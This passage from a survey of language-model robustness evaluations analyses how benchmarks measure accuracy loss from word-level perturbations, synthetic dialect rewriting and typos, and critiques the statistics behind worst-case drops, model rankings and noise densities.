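| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model loses 6 to 10 points of accuracy under its worst word-level perturbation, which is good evidence that the weakness is widespread. The differences between models are less certain. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests to see how much the averages depended on them, and the 95 per cent interval for the worst word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

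Putting quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest drop, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points to 21.9 per cent, roughly what guessing would score. With worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 10.7 per cent, well below guessing, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Such answers would be a failure for software that needs a fixed format, but a person might hardly notice the difference.

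Brittlebench also includes HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The models copied these changes into their programs, for example by writing the variable "numbers" with a space inside it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model lost only 3.2 points to word-level changes and gained 11.8 points from augmentation.

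Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. In a separate analysis of three word-level perturbations, it cut the accuracy drop for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.79 points to 2.38. These drops are smaller than those in the table partly because the analysis left out answers that the program couldn't read.

### When rankings change

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (Qwen and Llama) in 63 per cent of cases. Each case is the ranking on one test, and one swap between neighbours counts as a change. Spaces around punctuation barely affected average accuracy, yet the rank correlation with the original order was 0.91, where 1 would mean no change. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94, so near-ties probably account for some of the 63 per cent.

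The models' ranking is much steadier when averaged over the six tests. In the results without worked examples, none of the six word-level perturbations changes it. Among all 15 perturbations, nine leave it unchanged and six each swap one pair of adjacent models. The 63 per cent therefore matters more to a buyer choosing a model for one narrow task than to a buyer who wants a good general model.

Even a real change of ranking at $p = 1.0$ may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose model A scores 92 per cent on the original questions and 78 on the perturbed ones, while model B scores 90 and 84. B wins the perturbed test by six points. If a share $\pi$ of real inputs carries the perturbation, and the loss on those inputs is typical, A scores $92 - 14\pi$ and B scores $90 - 6\pi$. The two are equal when

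$$\pi = \frac{92 - 90}{14 - 6} = 0.25.$$

When 25 per cent of examples are perturbed, both models score 88.5. At 5 per cent, A leads by 91.3 to 89.7, so a buyer who relied on the ranking from the fully perturbed test would choose the worse model.

In Brittlebench, Qwen 3 32B leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points on the original questions but trails by 0.4 when the questions have typos. By the same calculation, Claude would overtake Qwen only if more than about 89 per cent of questions had typos as dense as the benchmark's.

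The comparison is much more useful when one model wins both tests, because the buyer then doesn't need to know how common typos are. Qwen 3 32B beats Qwen 3 8B by 3.0 points on the original questions and by 4.0 points with typos. It would therefore stay ahead whatever share of questions had typos, as long as users make typos in a typical mix of questions and their typos are like the program's.

### How much of the variation is brittleness?

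Romanou and colleagues also measure how often the same question changes between right and wrong. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, across all questions and all their versions. They split its variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{each question's average score})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\text{variance within each question}]}_{\text{sensitivity to wording}}.$$

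A question adds nothing to the second part if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and adds the most if the model gets half of them right. The *brittleness score* is the second part as a share of the total. It was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

A high brittleness score doesn't necessarily mean that many answers change. Suppose one model gets 96 of 100 questions right in every version and the other four right half the time. It scores 51 per cent. A second model always gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. It scores only 21 per cent, although five times as many of its answers are unstable. The first model scores higher because its results have so little other variation.

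The score also depends on which perturbations the designers include, since a harsher set would raise it. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so the second part includes changes that happened by chance as well as those the perturbation caused. For this reason, they describe the second part as an upper bound.

### Does competence make the test unnecessary?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust to light, meaning-preserving changes once they master a task. They suggest that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Accuracy and consistency were closely related in their own experiments, and they find a correlation of 0.91 between the two in an independent benchmark of questions about tables.

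That relationship is partly arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right must usually give the same answer to every version of a question. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a baseline in which every version of every question has the same independent chance of success. On film-review sentiment, the baseline is consistent on 33 to 54 per cent of questions, and the models on 81 to 94 per cent. But any model whose mistakes cluster on hard questions would beat this baseline, so the comparison shows that mistakes cluster, not that mastery produces robustness.

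The claim helps more with choosing tasks than with choosing models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of questions and the smaller on 56 per cent. The study left out closed models and used only 100 questions from each dataset. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 has a higher original score than Llama 3.3 70B, but typos lower its score more. Model size is also an unreliable guide. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) tested six models in Java, C++ and JavaScript and found that larger ones were sometimes more brittle.

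A tester could reasonably do less testing on easy tasks where a model already scores close to 100 per cent, because light perturbation doesn't lower accuracy much on them. Testers still need to compare two models directly when their scores on a harder task are similar.

### Reporting the worst result

A published accuracy drop can exceed the drop in real use because the test perturbs every example, and also because many papers report the worst of several results. Romanou and colleagues describe their figure for each group of perturbations as the largest drop on each test, averaged over the six tests. In the published tables, however, each word-level figure equals the average drop from one perturbation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the word-level figure of 6.49 points comes from runs of extra spaces. Typos lowered its accuracy by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.19.

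Reporting the average drop instead of the worst drop can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest worst-case drop of the eight models, but Qwen 3 32B has the smallest average drop, at 2.5 points against Claude's 3.2. Reporting the worst drop can also hide improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, yet its worst paraphrase drop appears as 0.00.

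Code benchmarks often apply the same random transformation to a problem several times and count the worst result. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for programming problems. It makes five random versions of each prompt, and the model passes only if it solves all five. To pass a whole category of transformations, the model must pass under every transformation in it. With ten transformations of the problem description, that can mean solving 50 versions of one problem. CodeGen-16B-mono, an early code model, solved 30.5 per cent of the original HumanEval problems but 12.8 per cent under this rule. Later work, including *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), still uses these metrics.

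The resulting drop grows with the number of versions drawn for each problem. Suppose each version of a problem that the model can normally solve has an independent 5 per cent chance of making it fail. The chance of at least one failure is 5 per cent with one version, 23 per cent with five and 92 per cent with 50. Real failures cluster on fragile problems, so the drop grows more slowly. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of versions from one to ten, the drop grew and then began to level off. They chose five to balance the strength of the test against the computation it required.

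The chance of any failure among five versions is a sensible measure for a programmer who needs a tool to work however a request is worded. But it overstates the loss for someone who sends one version and uses the answer. It also favours the original prompt, which needs only one success, while the perturbed prompts need five. Even if a transformation were harmless, a 1 per cent chance of an accidental failure on each run would produce a drop of about 4 points, from 99 per cent to 95. Wang and colleagues turned off random sampling to prevent such accidents, but the reruns by Kübler and colleagues show that some remain.

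Choosing a maximum also biases the result upward when the measurements are noisy. Each measured drop is the true drop plus an error, and the largest of several is likely to have a positive error. Suppose each of six perturbations lowers accuracy by exactly 4 points, and a test measures the drops with independent errors and a standard error of 1.1 points. The largest measured drop will average about 5.4 points, and its excess above the true 4 grows with more perturbations.

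Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study it on leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*, where it raises the top scores and lowers the bottom ones. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that luck inflated the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. Among equally good models, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The worst perturbation is at the bottom of a similar list, so its accuracy looks too low and its drop too large. In Brittlebench, this bias is probably much smaller than the real differences between perturbations, such as the 6.3-point gap between extra spaces and punctuation spaces for Claude Opus 4.5. The bias matters more in small tests where many perturbations have similar effects.

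A tester can remove the bias by using half the items to find the worst perturbation and the other half to measure its drop. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends the same separation for people who try several prompts and keep the best. To check only whether the largest drop could be luck, a tester with results from several benchmarks can use a test from Kübler and colleagues. The test replaces the changed answers on each benchmark with fair coin tosses, records the largest standardised drop, and repeats this many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a drop as large as the one observed.

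## Do synthetic dialect tests overstate what speakers experience?

Someone who writes in a dialect may use it in every message, so a test that puts dialect into every example can match how often that person uses it. But current tests use more dialect grammar than people do, which probably overstates the drop in accuracy that speakers experience, and they leave out speakers' vocabulary and spelling, which may understate it. Either error can be larger, so the tests can overstate or understate the drop overall.

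### How a program writes dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the sentence "She is always studying." A parser, which labels the grammatical role of each word, identifies "studying" as the main verb and "is" as its auxiliary. A rule for African American English, called zero copula, deletes "is" and gives "She always studying." Combining it with a second rule, habitual "be", gives "She always be studying." The sentence describes the same person doing the same thing, so a question containing it keeps its answer.

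A speaker might use any of the three versions, depending on who is listening, but a program that applies both rules at every opportunity produces only the last.

The *VALUE* team built such a program for their 2022 stress test. It has rules for 11 grammatical features of African American English and a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs, such as "sister" and "sista". Three fluent speakers judged each of 2,556 altered sentences, and a majority accepted every kind of grammatical change they assessed at least 91 per cent of the time. But they were judging whether each change made sense in the dialect, and a sentence can pass that test with more dialect features than anyone would use at once. In early rounds, they disagreed mostly about what people could comfortably say in a given social setting, and much less about grammar.

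*Multi-VALUE* extended the method to 50 English dialects and 189 features. How often the program applies a feature depends on how an atlas of English dialects rates it: 100 per cent of the time if it is pervasive or obligatory, 60 if it is neither pervasive nor rare, 30 if it is rare and 0 if linguists have not found it. For example, one rule turns "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold." The atlas lists this construction as pervasive or obligatory in Colloquial Singapore English and rare in Philippine English, so the program always uses it for the first and 30 per cent of the time for the second.

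These rates are rough guesses at density, meaning how often a speaker uses a feature when the chance arises. The atlas records how common a feature is in a community. If nearly everyone in a community drops "is", but each person does so only half the time, a rate of 100 per cent doubles the true density. A rate of 30 per cent is also high for a rare feature. Pan and colleagues describe the uncommon rules as deliberately weighted upwards for stress testing.

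### Speakers' corrections

*Multi-VALUE* also checked its synthetic text against a *gold test set*, meaning examples that people have written or corrected. The examples came from CoQA, a set of conversations in which a user asks a series of questions about a passage. The program altered 6,825 of the 7,983 questions for Indian English, and 1,726 for Chicano English, which is much closer to standard American English. Speakers of each dialect then reviewed the altered questions and rephrased or removed any changes they found ungrammatical.

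The table shows F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of a model's answer match those of the reference answer. Drops are in points.

| Model and dialect | Standard English | Synthetic | Gold | Synthetic drop | Gold drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Indian English | 77.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa, Indian English | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| BERT, Chicano English | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
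| RoBERTa, Chicano English | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For Indian English, the drop on synthetic data is 1.3 times the drop on gold data with BERT and 1.4 times with RoBERTa. For Chicano English, the two drops are nearly equal, but both are so small that there was little to overstate.

The ratio depends on the model as well as on the text, so it would be a mistake to divide every synthetic dialect drop by 1.3 or 1.4. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and these versions had learned the task from questions in standard English. When the researchers trained them on synthetic Indian English instead, the overstatement almost disappeared. BERT scored 75.1 on both the synthetic and the gold questions, and RoBERTa scored 80.3 on the synthetic questions and 80.5 on the gold ones.

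The percentages printed beside these scores in the paper are the drop divided by the dialect score, not the original score. BERT's largest drop, 15.7 points on Colloquial Singapore English, therefore appears as 25.4 per cent, though it is 20 per cent of the original score.

### Excess density or bad text?

The researchers expected the synthetic drop to be somewhat too large, because the program may use more dialect features than some annotators naturally would. They conclude that synthetic results are "a lower bound on performance", which makes the synthetic drop an upper bound on the speakers' loss. The Indian English results fit that conclusion but give little support to the explanation that the program uses more dialect features.

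Annotators judged 66.1 per cent of the Indian English transformations to be accurate. These questions, about 4,500 in all, were left as the program wrote them, so they are identical in both test sets. If one of them contains three dialect features where a speaker would use one, the gold set has the same excess. The difference between the two scores has to come from the other 2,300 or so questions, in which annotators found something ungrammatical, including any effect that correcting them had on later answers in the same conversation. So the comparison mostly measures the harm done by ungrammatical text, and it could miss many questions that contain more dialect features than a speaker would use.

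The synthetic drop may also be larger because more of the synthetic questions contain dialect. After the corrections, 5,289 questions still contained dialect, 1,536 fewer than before. If the researchers changed those 1,536 back to standard English, 66 per cent of the gold questions contain dialect, compared with 85 per cent of the synthetic ones. That difference alone would make the synthetic drop about 1.3 times as large as the gold one, which would explain nearly all of the overstatement for BERT and most of it for RoBERTa. If they instead removed those questions, the gold share is 82 per cent, which is too close to 85 to explain the overstatement.

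When an annotator deletes a clumsy change, that part of the question goes back to standard English, but Indian speakers might well use a different dialect form that the program doesn't have. If so, the gold set contains too little dialect, and the true drop is larger than the drop on the gold set.

The effect of packing many dialect features into a question is also hard to separate from the effect of badly converted text, because errors accumulate. For 74 of the 92 rules tested, annotators accepted the result more than 95 per cent of the time. But if a question contains eight changes, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is only 66 per cent. The researchers attribute the low accuracy for Indian English to its many features. Using fewer features per question would therefore reduce both problems.

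A better check would have speakers write their own questions without first seeing the program's version. The annotators never reviewed the 1,158 questions that the program had left unchanged, so those stayed in standard English even if a speaker would have phrased them differently.

### Newer models

Pan and colleagues ran the same program on questions for three later models, including GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 2.3 points in Indian English and 3.1 in Singapore English. Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, lost 4.2 and 5.6. RoBERTa had lost 5.7 and 13.0 F1 points on CoQA. The smaller drops may be partly due to the task, since a model that misreads a yes-or-no question still has a good chance of answering correctly.

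That study's headline figure, a reduction in accuracy of up to 20 per cent, comes from a different measure. Pan and colleagues took only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and counted how many it got wrong in dialect. This leaves out the questions it got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. On MMLU in Singapore English, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, lost 21.6 per cent of its correct answers, yet its overall accuracy was 34.1 per cent in both standard English and dialect. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so many of the answers it lost were probably lucky guesses.

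Their net figures can also mislead, because they compare accuracy on the altered questions with accuracy on the whole standard set. This hardly matters for Indian and Singapore English, where the program altered more than 99 per cent of the BoolQ questions. For Chicano English, it altered only 58 per cent of the MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points in Chicano English, more than in any other dialect. But on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, its accuracy fell less in Chicano English than in any of the other five dialects. The altered questions were probably harder than the rest even in standard English.

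A few constructions cause much of the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues singled out three rules: using "it" for "there" (as in "It's some food in the fridge"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and replacing "you" with "y'all". In questions where one of these rules could apply, that rule alone accounted for at least 45 per cent of the dialect's accuracy drop, and for 64 to 85 per cent in the American dialects. Measuring how often people use a few such constructions when they type to a model may therefore be enough to show how much a synthetic test overstates the drop.

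*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed much less of each question. It used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks in 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English. For the dialects, it kept only the features with the atlas's highest rating. The model took one feature at a time and applied it if the sentence had a place for it. A second model then checked that the meaning had not changed. Across all 38 varieties, between 76 and 95 per cent of the items in each benchmark changed, with an average of two or three features per item. In the dialect versions of ARC, a set of science questions, only 70 per cent of items changed, with an average of 1.7 features.

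With this lighter treatment, strong models from 2025 lost little on most tasks. On average across the 18 dialects, OpenAI's o4-mini lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 0.7 on ARC, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.1 on GSM8K, the school maths problems. But Gemini lost 11.7 points on WinoGrande, where the model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

The rewriting itself may have caused some of that loss. WinoGrande was the most heavily altered of the six benchmarks, with about three features per item, and its answers depend on small clues that a changed pronoun or verb could destroy. Annotators examined a sample of the changes that the checking model had accepted and found that about one in six had altered the meaning, so a person would fail those items too.

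### Email agents at density 1.0

The scores above all come from question answering. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, asked whether dialect stops an email assistant from doing what a user wants. They used three benchmarks:

- EnronQA has 400 questions about the contents of people's email archives. The system finds the relevant emails and answers from them.
- ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent acts for the user by calling software tools. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent takes every required action and no incorrect one.
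- WorkBench has 90 email tasks, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the mailbox and other records in exactly the right state.

Chen and colleagues ran the requests through the Multi-VALUE program at a feature density of 1.0, which they describe as a deliberate worst case. They left names, addresses and times unchanged. They kept a dialect version only if at least two documented features had changed and a language model judged it equivalent to the original request. They also had a language model rewrite each request in several styles, including an indirect one. In the indirect style, a user might ask an agent to move a meeting by writing "Friday would suit me better for that 3 pm with Priya" instead of "Move my 3 pm with Priya to Friday."

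The table gives the drops in percentage points for gpt-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model. The numbers in brackets are p-values, not application probabilities. Each is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the rewording had no effect.

| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on original requests | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | 3.9 (0.001) | 14.7 (0.004) | 1.9 (0.509) |
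| Colloquial Singapore English | 2.6 (0.021) | 8.7 (0.028) | 7.0 (0.047) |
| Black South African English | 2.7 (0.021) | 0.0 (1.000) | 0.7 (0.805) |
| Nigerian English | 2.7 (0.031) | 6.8 (0.057) | 0.4 (0.870) |
| Indirect phrasing | 3.2 (0.007) | 22.4 (below 0.001) | 10.7 (0.002) |
| Formal phrasing | 1.0 (0.388) | 13.9 (below 0.001) | 12.2 (0.003) |

Seven of the 12 dialect results have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Chen and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of tests. If the threshold is divided by 12 to do so, Indian English on EnronQA clearly passes, Indian English on ToolTalk is borderline, and the rest fail. The agent benchmarks are also small. The 14.7-point drop on ToolTalk is about seven conversations, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 4.7 to 25.3 points.

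The effect of a dialect also varies by model. Black South African English made no difference to gpt-5.6-terra's score on ToolTalk but lowered the score of gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model, by 18.0 points. For a third model, Kimi-K2.6, none of the eight dialect results was significant.

Indirect phrasing hurt performance more than any dialect did on both agent benchmarks, even though the researchers packed as many dialect features into the text as they could. The agent usually failed by leaving out a required action. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions it took fell by 11.3 points, while its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. Success fell by 22.4 points, about twice as much, because one missed action fails a whole conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent relies on requests being stated outright. The original verb, such as "move", remained the main verb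 in only 5 per cent of the indirect ToolTalk messages.

Like the dialect figures, the 22.4-point figure comes from rewording requests throughout the test, but most people hint only some of the time. The WorkBench figure for indirect phrasing is less reliable, because only 64 of the 90 rewrites passed the researchers' checks. Many of the others no longer specified which record to change.

It isn't clear how heavily "density 1.0" alters the text. The setting could mean that every feature applies at every eligible site, even features with default rates of 60 or 30 per cent, or it could mean that the program uses its default rates in full. In a sentence with one eligible site for each of three features, with default rates of 100, 60 and 30 per cent, the first reading gives three changes and the second gives an average of 1.9.

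The documentation doesn't settle the matter. According to the *Multi-VALUE* project page, users can adjust density by turning features on or off or by adding some randomness, but the page defines no numerical scale. The instructions for the *Multi-VALUE* software package show how to choose a dialect and transform a sentence, but include no density setting. Chen and colleagues fixed a random seed, which may mean that some changes were left to chance, though the program might also use random numbers to choose between alternative forms. If some changes were left to chance, the test was a normal run of the program, and the worst case would change more features. A benchmark could avoid the ambiguity by publishing the average number of features changed per request.

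### Features that the rules leave out

A program that applies all its dialect rules everywhere can still write text with less dialect than real speech. Han found this with rules for five regional dialects of Korean, measuring dialect by counting words that carry known regional markers.

The markers in the rules came from one part of a collection of recorded conversations. In a separate part, between 33 and 52 per cent of each region's distinct dialect word forms were ones the rules couldn't produce at any probability.

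The rules can be applied more often when the source text is more conversational. In one comparison that started from written prose, they could be applied 39 per cent as often as in real dialect. When Han asked for colloquial sentences instead, the figure rose to 80 per cent. English dialect benchmarks that start from exam questions may also have too few places to apply the rules, since few people would phrase a question to a chatbot the way an exam does.

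Han's experiments also cast doubt on how well corrected text can test a set of rules. Han trained a model on synthetic dialect and measured how much of the benefit of training on real dialect it recovered. The model recovered 92 per cent when judged by markers that the rules could insert. Han then withheld a fifth of the markers from the rules and trained a second model, which recovered only 8 per cent when judged by the withheld markers alone. The second model did no worse at understanding dialect or identifying the region, so the marker score had mostly measured whether the rules and the test covered the same markers. The Multi-VALUE gold sets share most of their features with the program that wrote their first draft, so this overlap may partly explain why BERT and RoBERTa scored well on them after training on synthetic Indian English.

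The Korean study provides limited evidence about English benchmarks. Han studied training data and did not measure how far accuracy falls when a user writes in dialect. Han used one base model and no human judges, and gives no figure for the gap that remains at a probability of 1.0 because the early estimates can't be reproduced. Korean rules that swap words and endings may also miss more of a dialect than English rules for grammar do.

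The rules for English dialects also leave things out. The *Multi-VALUE* team excluded vocabulary because they knew of no systematic rules for it, and they based their spellings on linguists' transcripts of speech, which may differ from how speakers write. The earlier *VALUE* benchmark did swap words and spellings, and those swaps altered at least half the items in seven of eight datasets. *Trans-EnV* has a similar gap. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* (2026) includes an example of *Trans-EnV*'s Irish English in which the only change to vocabulary or spelling is the introduction of "thou", which Irish annotators flagged as archaic.

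A simple model shows how these errors combine. For each dialect feature $f$, let $h_f$ be the accuracy lost when it appears at every eligible site, $q_f$ the rate at which the program uses it, and $r_f$ the rate at which speakers do. Let $E$ be the loss caused by text that no speaker would write. If losses add up and grow in proportion to the rate, then

$$D_{\text{synthetic}} - D_{\text{speakers}} = \sum_{\text{covered}} (q_f - r_f)\,h_f + E - \sum_{\text{left out}} r_f\,h_f.$$

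Suppose the program omits "is" at every opportunity, which lowers accuracy by 4 points, and its ungrammatical sentences lower it by another point, so the benchmark reports a 5-point drop. Speakers omit "is" only half the time, which lowers accuracy by 2 points, but their vocabulary and spelling lower it by 4 more, for a total of 6. The benchmark therefore understates the drop speakers experience, even though the program omits "is" twice as often as they do.

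The Multi-VALUE gold sets can't reveal this kind of understatement, because correcting the program's sentences removes its mistakes but adds little of what it left out. Comparing the program's output with text that speakers write themselves can reveal it. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and co-authors in which African American English written by people lowered models' performance more than the program's version did. For that dialect, the synthetic drop was therefore at most an upper bound on the loss from the grammatical features that the rules include, not on everything speakers lose.

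## How much harm do typos and informal spelling do at realistic rates?

Good counts of real typing errors are scarce, and many benchmarks use far more errors than people make. Brittlebench misspells about half the words in every question by default, while the true rate in quick, informal English is probably nearer one word in ten. At that rate, most of the models tested lose a few points of accuracy or none. But the harm doesn't always shrink in proportion to the errors. In one test, a program that changed only one word in nine caused 45 per cent of the harm seen at full density.

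### How often people misspell words

The figures below cover different kinds of writing and measure different things. The first two come from a 2014 study of texting by Lyddy and colleagues and a 2013 study of social media by Baldwin and colleagues, both cited in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The third comes from Palin and colleagues' phone-typing experiment. *PromptSet* (2024) is a collection of prompts that programmers wrote into their software. The chatbot figure comes from the 1,000 real conversations that Liu and colleagues compared with simulated ones.

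| Writing | Year of study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students' text messages | 2014 | Words not in standard spelling | About 25% |
| Tweets | 2013 | Words missing from a dictionary | About 25%, against 17% in edited English |
| Sentences copied on phones | 2019 | Characters left wrong | 2.34% |
| Prompts saved in software | 2024 | Prompts containing a typo | About 1 in 8 |
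| Chatbot conversations | 2026 | Errors flagged by a grammar checker | 9.17, unit not stated |

About a quarter of the words in tweets were missing from the dictionary, but they weren't necessarily all misspelled. Edited English contains few typos, yet 17 per cent of its words were missing too, presumably because many were names or technical terms. The rate for tweets is about 8 percentage points higher, and some of that difference will be slang. But a dictionary can't detect a typo that produces another word, such as "form" for "from".

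The texting figure includes deliberate nonstandard spellings, such as "u" for "you", that probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

Automatic checkers also flag words that are not mistakes. In *PromptSet*, a spell checker flagged nearly 28,000 words. The researchers removed capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989, then checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33 to 40 per cent were real mistakes. The estimate of one prompt in eight allows for this, but it describes text that programmers saved for repeated use, and people probably type chat messages less carefully.

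Chatbot users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. They made about six errors per 100 words if 9.17 is the number of errors per conversation, or about nine if it is already a rate per 100 words. Here too, some of the flagged errors will be false alarms. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 to simulate users, the same checker gave scores of only 2 to 3, so a test that relies on simulated users may contain too few errors.

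None of these figures is an exact count of typos, but together they suggest that at most about one word in ten is misspelled in informal English. At that rate, 89 per cent of 21-word messages would contain an error if errors were independent, so a benchmark that perturbs every message exaggerates the harm mainly by changing too many words in each. Seven in eight of programmers' saved prompts contain no typo, so for those, perturbing every prompt adds much more to the exaggeration.

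### Biased verdicts at five densities

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges of whether text is socially biased. Ryu and colleagues tested how typos and informal spelling affect those verdicts, using their FABLE benchmark. Each item describes two named people and asks a question that may invite a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, wrote 3,822 responses to such questions. Four judges then decided whether each response favoured the first person, the second or neither.

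A program altered every response in five ways:

- The typo rule hits a neighbouring key, swaps two letters or deletes one.
- The informal rule writes "dont" for "don't" and "u" for "you", stretches words and adds fillers such as "lol".
- The punctuation rule removes punctuation marks and capital letters.
- The colloquial rule is like the informal one but ends sentences with particles such as "lah" or "yaar".
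- The combined rule applies informal spelling, then typos, then the punctuation rule.

Ryu and colleagues ran each rule at densities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. For typos, density is the chance of changing each word of three or more letters. They applied each rule to every example, so for each rule only the density varied. They treat 0.3 as closest to real text and 1.0 as an upper bound.

The table shows how many responses each judge called neutral in the original version and biased after the program added typos. The last Gemma count is the published total for all four judges minus the other three counts.

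| Judge | Density 0.3 | Density 1.0 | First count as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 403 | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 166 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 36 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 32 | 97% |

If harm were proportional to density, Llama would have changed 121 neutral verdicts at 0.3, about half the true number. Part of the gap arises because the share of words altered was not proportional to the density setting. The typo rule skipped short words, so it altered only 76 per cent of words at 1.0, compared with 27 per cent at 0.3. Scaling by these shares predicts 144 changed verdicts, which is still far too low.

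The percentages for GPT-5.4 and Gemma are much less reliable. GPT-5.4 changed only 1.7 per cent of its verdicts in any direction at density 0.3, which is within the range of accidental changes that Kübler and colleagues found in an unchanged model. If 20 of GPT-5.4's newly biased verdicts at each density were accidental, typos would account for only 10 and 16, and the share would fall from 83 to 63 per cent.

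These numbers measure changed verdicts, not losses of accuracy. Ryu and colleagues compared each judge's verdict on the altered text with its verdict on the original, and did not establish which was right. The typo rule also garbled people's names, so a judge may sometimes have confused one person with another. The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions, each repeated with 91 pairs of names, but the effect appeared on nearly every question. With combined noise at 0.3, Llama changed more verdicts from neutral to biased than the reverse on 41 of the 42, and equal numbers each way on the other.

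The evidence that 0.3 is realistic is weak. It consists mainly of the texting figure, and Ryu and colleagues did not calibrate their noise against a collection of real messages. A density of 0.1, at which the typo rule altered 11.5 per cent of words, is closer to the excess found in tweets and to the error rate of phone typists. Across the four judges, typos turned 288 neutral verdicts into biased ones at 0.1, 413 at 0.3 and 637 at 1.0. So even if the true density is only 0.1, typos would still do a large part of the harm they do at full density.

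The choice of judge mattered more than the noise density. With all three kinds of noise combined at a density of 0.3, Llama changed 12.3 per cent of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 changed 2.1 per cent and Gemma changed 1.8 per cent.

### Ratios and combined noise

Typos rarely changed Llama's verdicts from biased to neutral. At density 0.3, 240 verdicts changed from neutral to biased and only two changed from biased to neutral, a ratio of 120. At full density, the counts were 403 and eight, a ratio of 50. Because full density produced more newly biased verdicts but a lower ratio, a test at full density can give an upper bound on the number of newly biased verdicts at lower densities, but not on the ratio.

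The difference between the two counts is more useful than their ratio for measuring how much of a collection is biased. Typos raised the share of responses that Llama called biased by 6.2 percentage points at a density of 0.3 and by 10.3 points at 1.0, so here the full-density result is an upper bound. The ratio is also very sensitive to chance. Two more changes from biased to neutral at 0.3 would have cut it from 120 to 60.

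Real messages often combine typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation. At a density of 0.3, the combined rule produced 288 newly biased verdicts from Llama, compared with 240 for typos alone, and 178 from Qwen3, compared with 112. Typos alone produced 166 from Qwen3 at full density, when every word of three or more letters was misspelled. Testing only typos, even at full density, can therefore underestimate the harm from a mixture at a much lower density.

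Ryu and colleagues suggest that combined noise does more harm because each kind removes a different clue to the meaning. Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, that the combined rule changes more characters. The table pairs settings of the two rules that have similar edit distances, scaled by length. The counts are totals for the four judges.

| Typos: density | Edit distance | Newly biased verdicts | Combined: density | Edit distance | Newly biased verdicts |
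|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 413 | 0.1 | 23.7% | 408 |
| 0.7 | 42.3% | 528 | 0.3 | 42.5% | 530 |
| 1.0 | 50.6% | 637 | 0.5 | 53.2% | 633 |

In each row, the two rules changed about the same amount of text and did almost the same harm. This is a good reason to compare noise programs by edit distance instead of by their settings.

Edit distance doesn't fully explain the harm, however. Informal spelling produced 433 newly biased verdicts at density 0.3 with an edit distance of only 17.4 per cent. That count varied less with density, from 327 at 0.1 to 513 at 1.0, partly because the program rewrites contractions such as "don't" at every setting. Removing punctuation and capitals did the least harm, with 254 newly biased verdicts at full density.

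### Accuracy when few words are wrong

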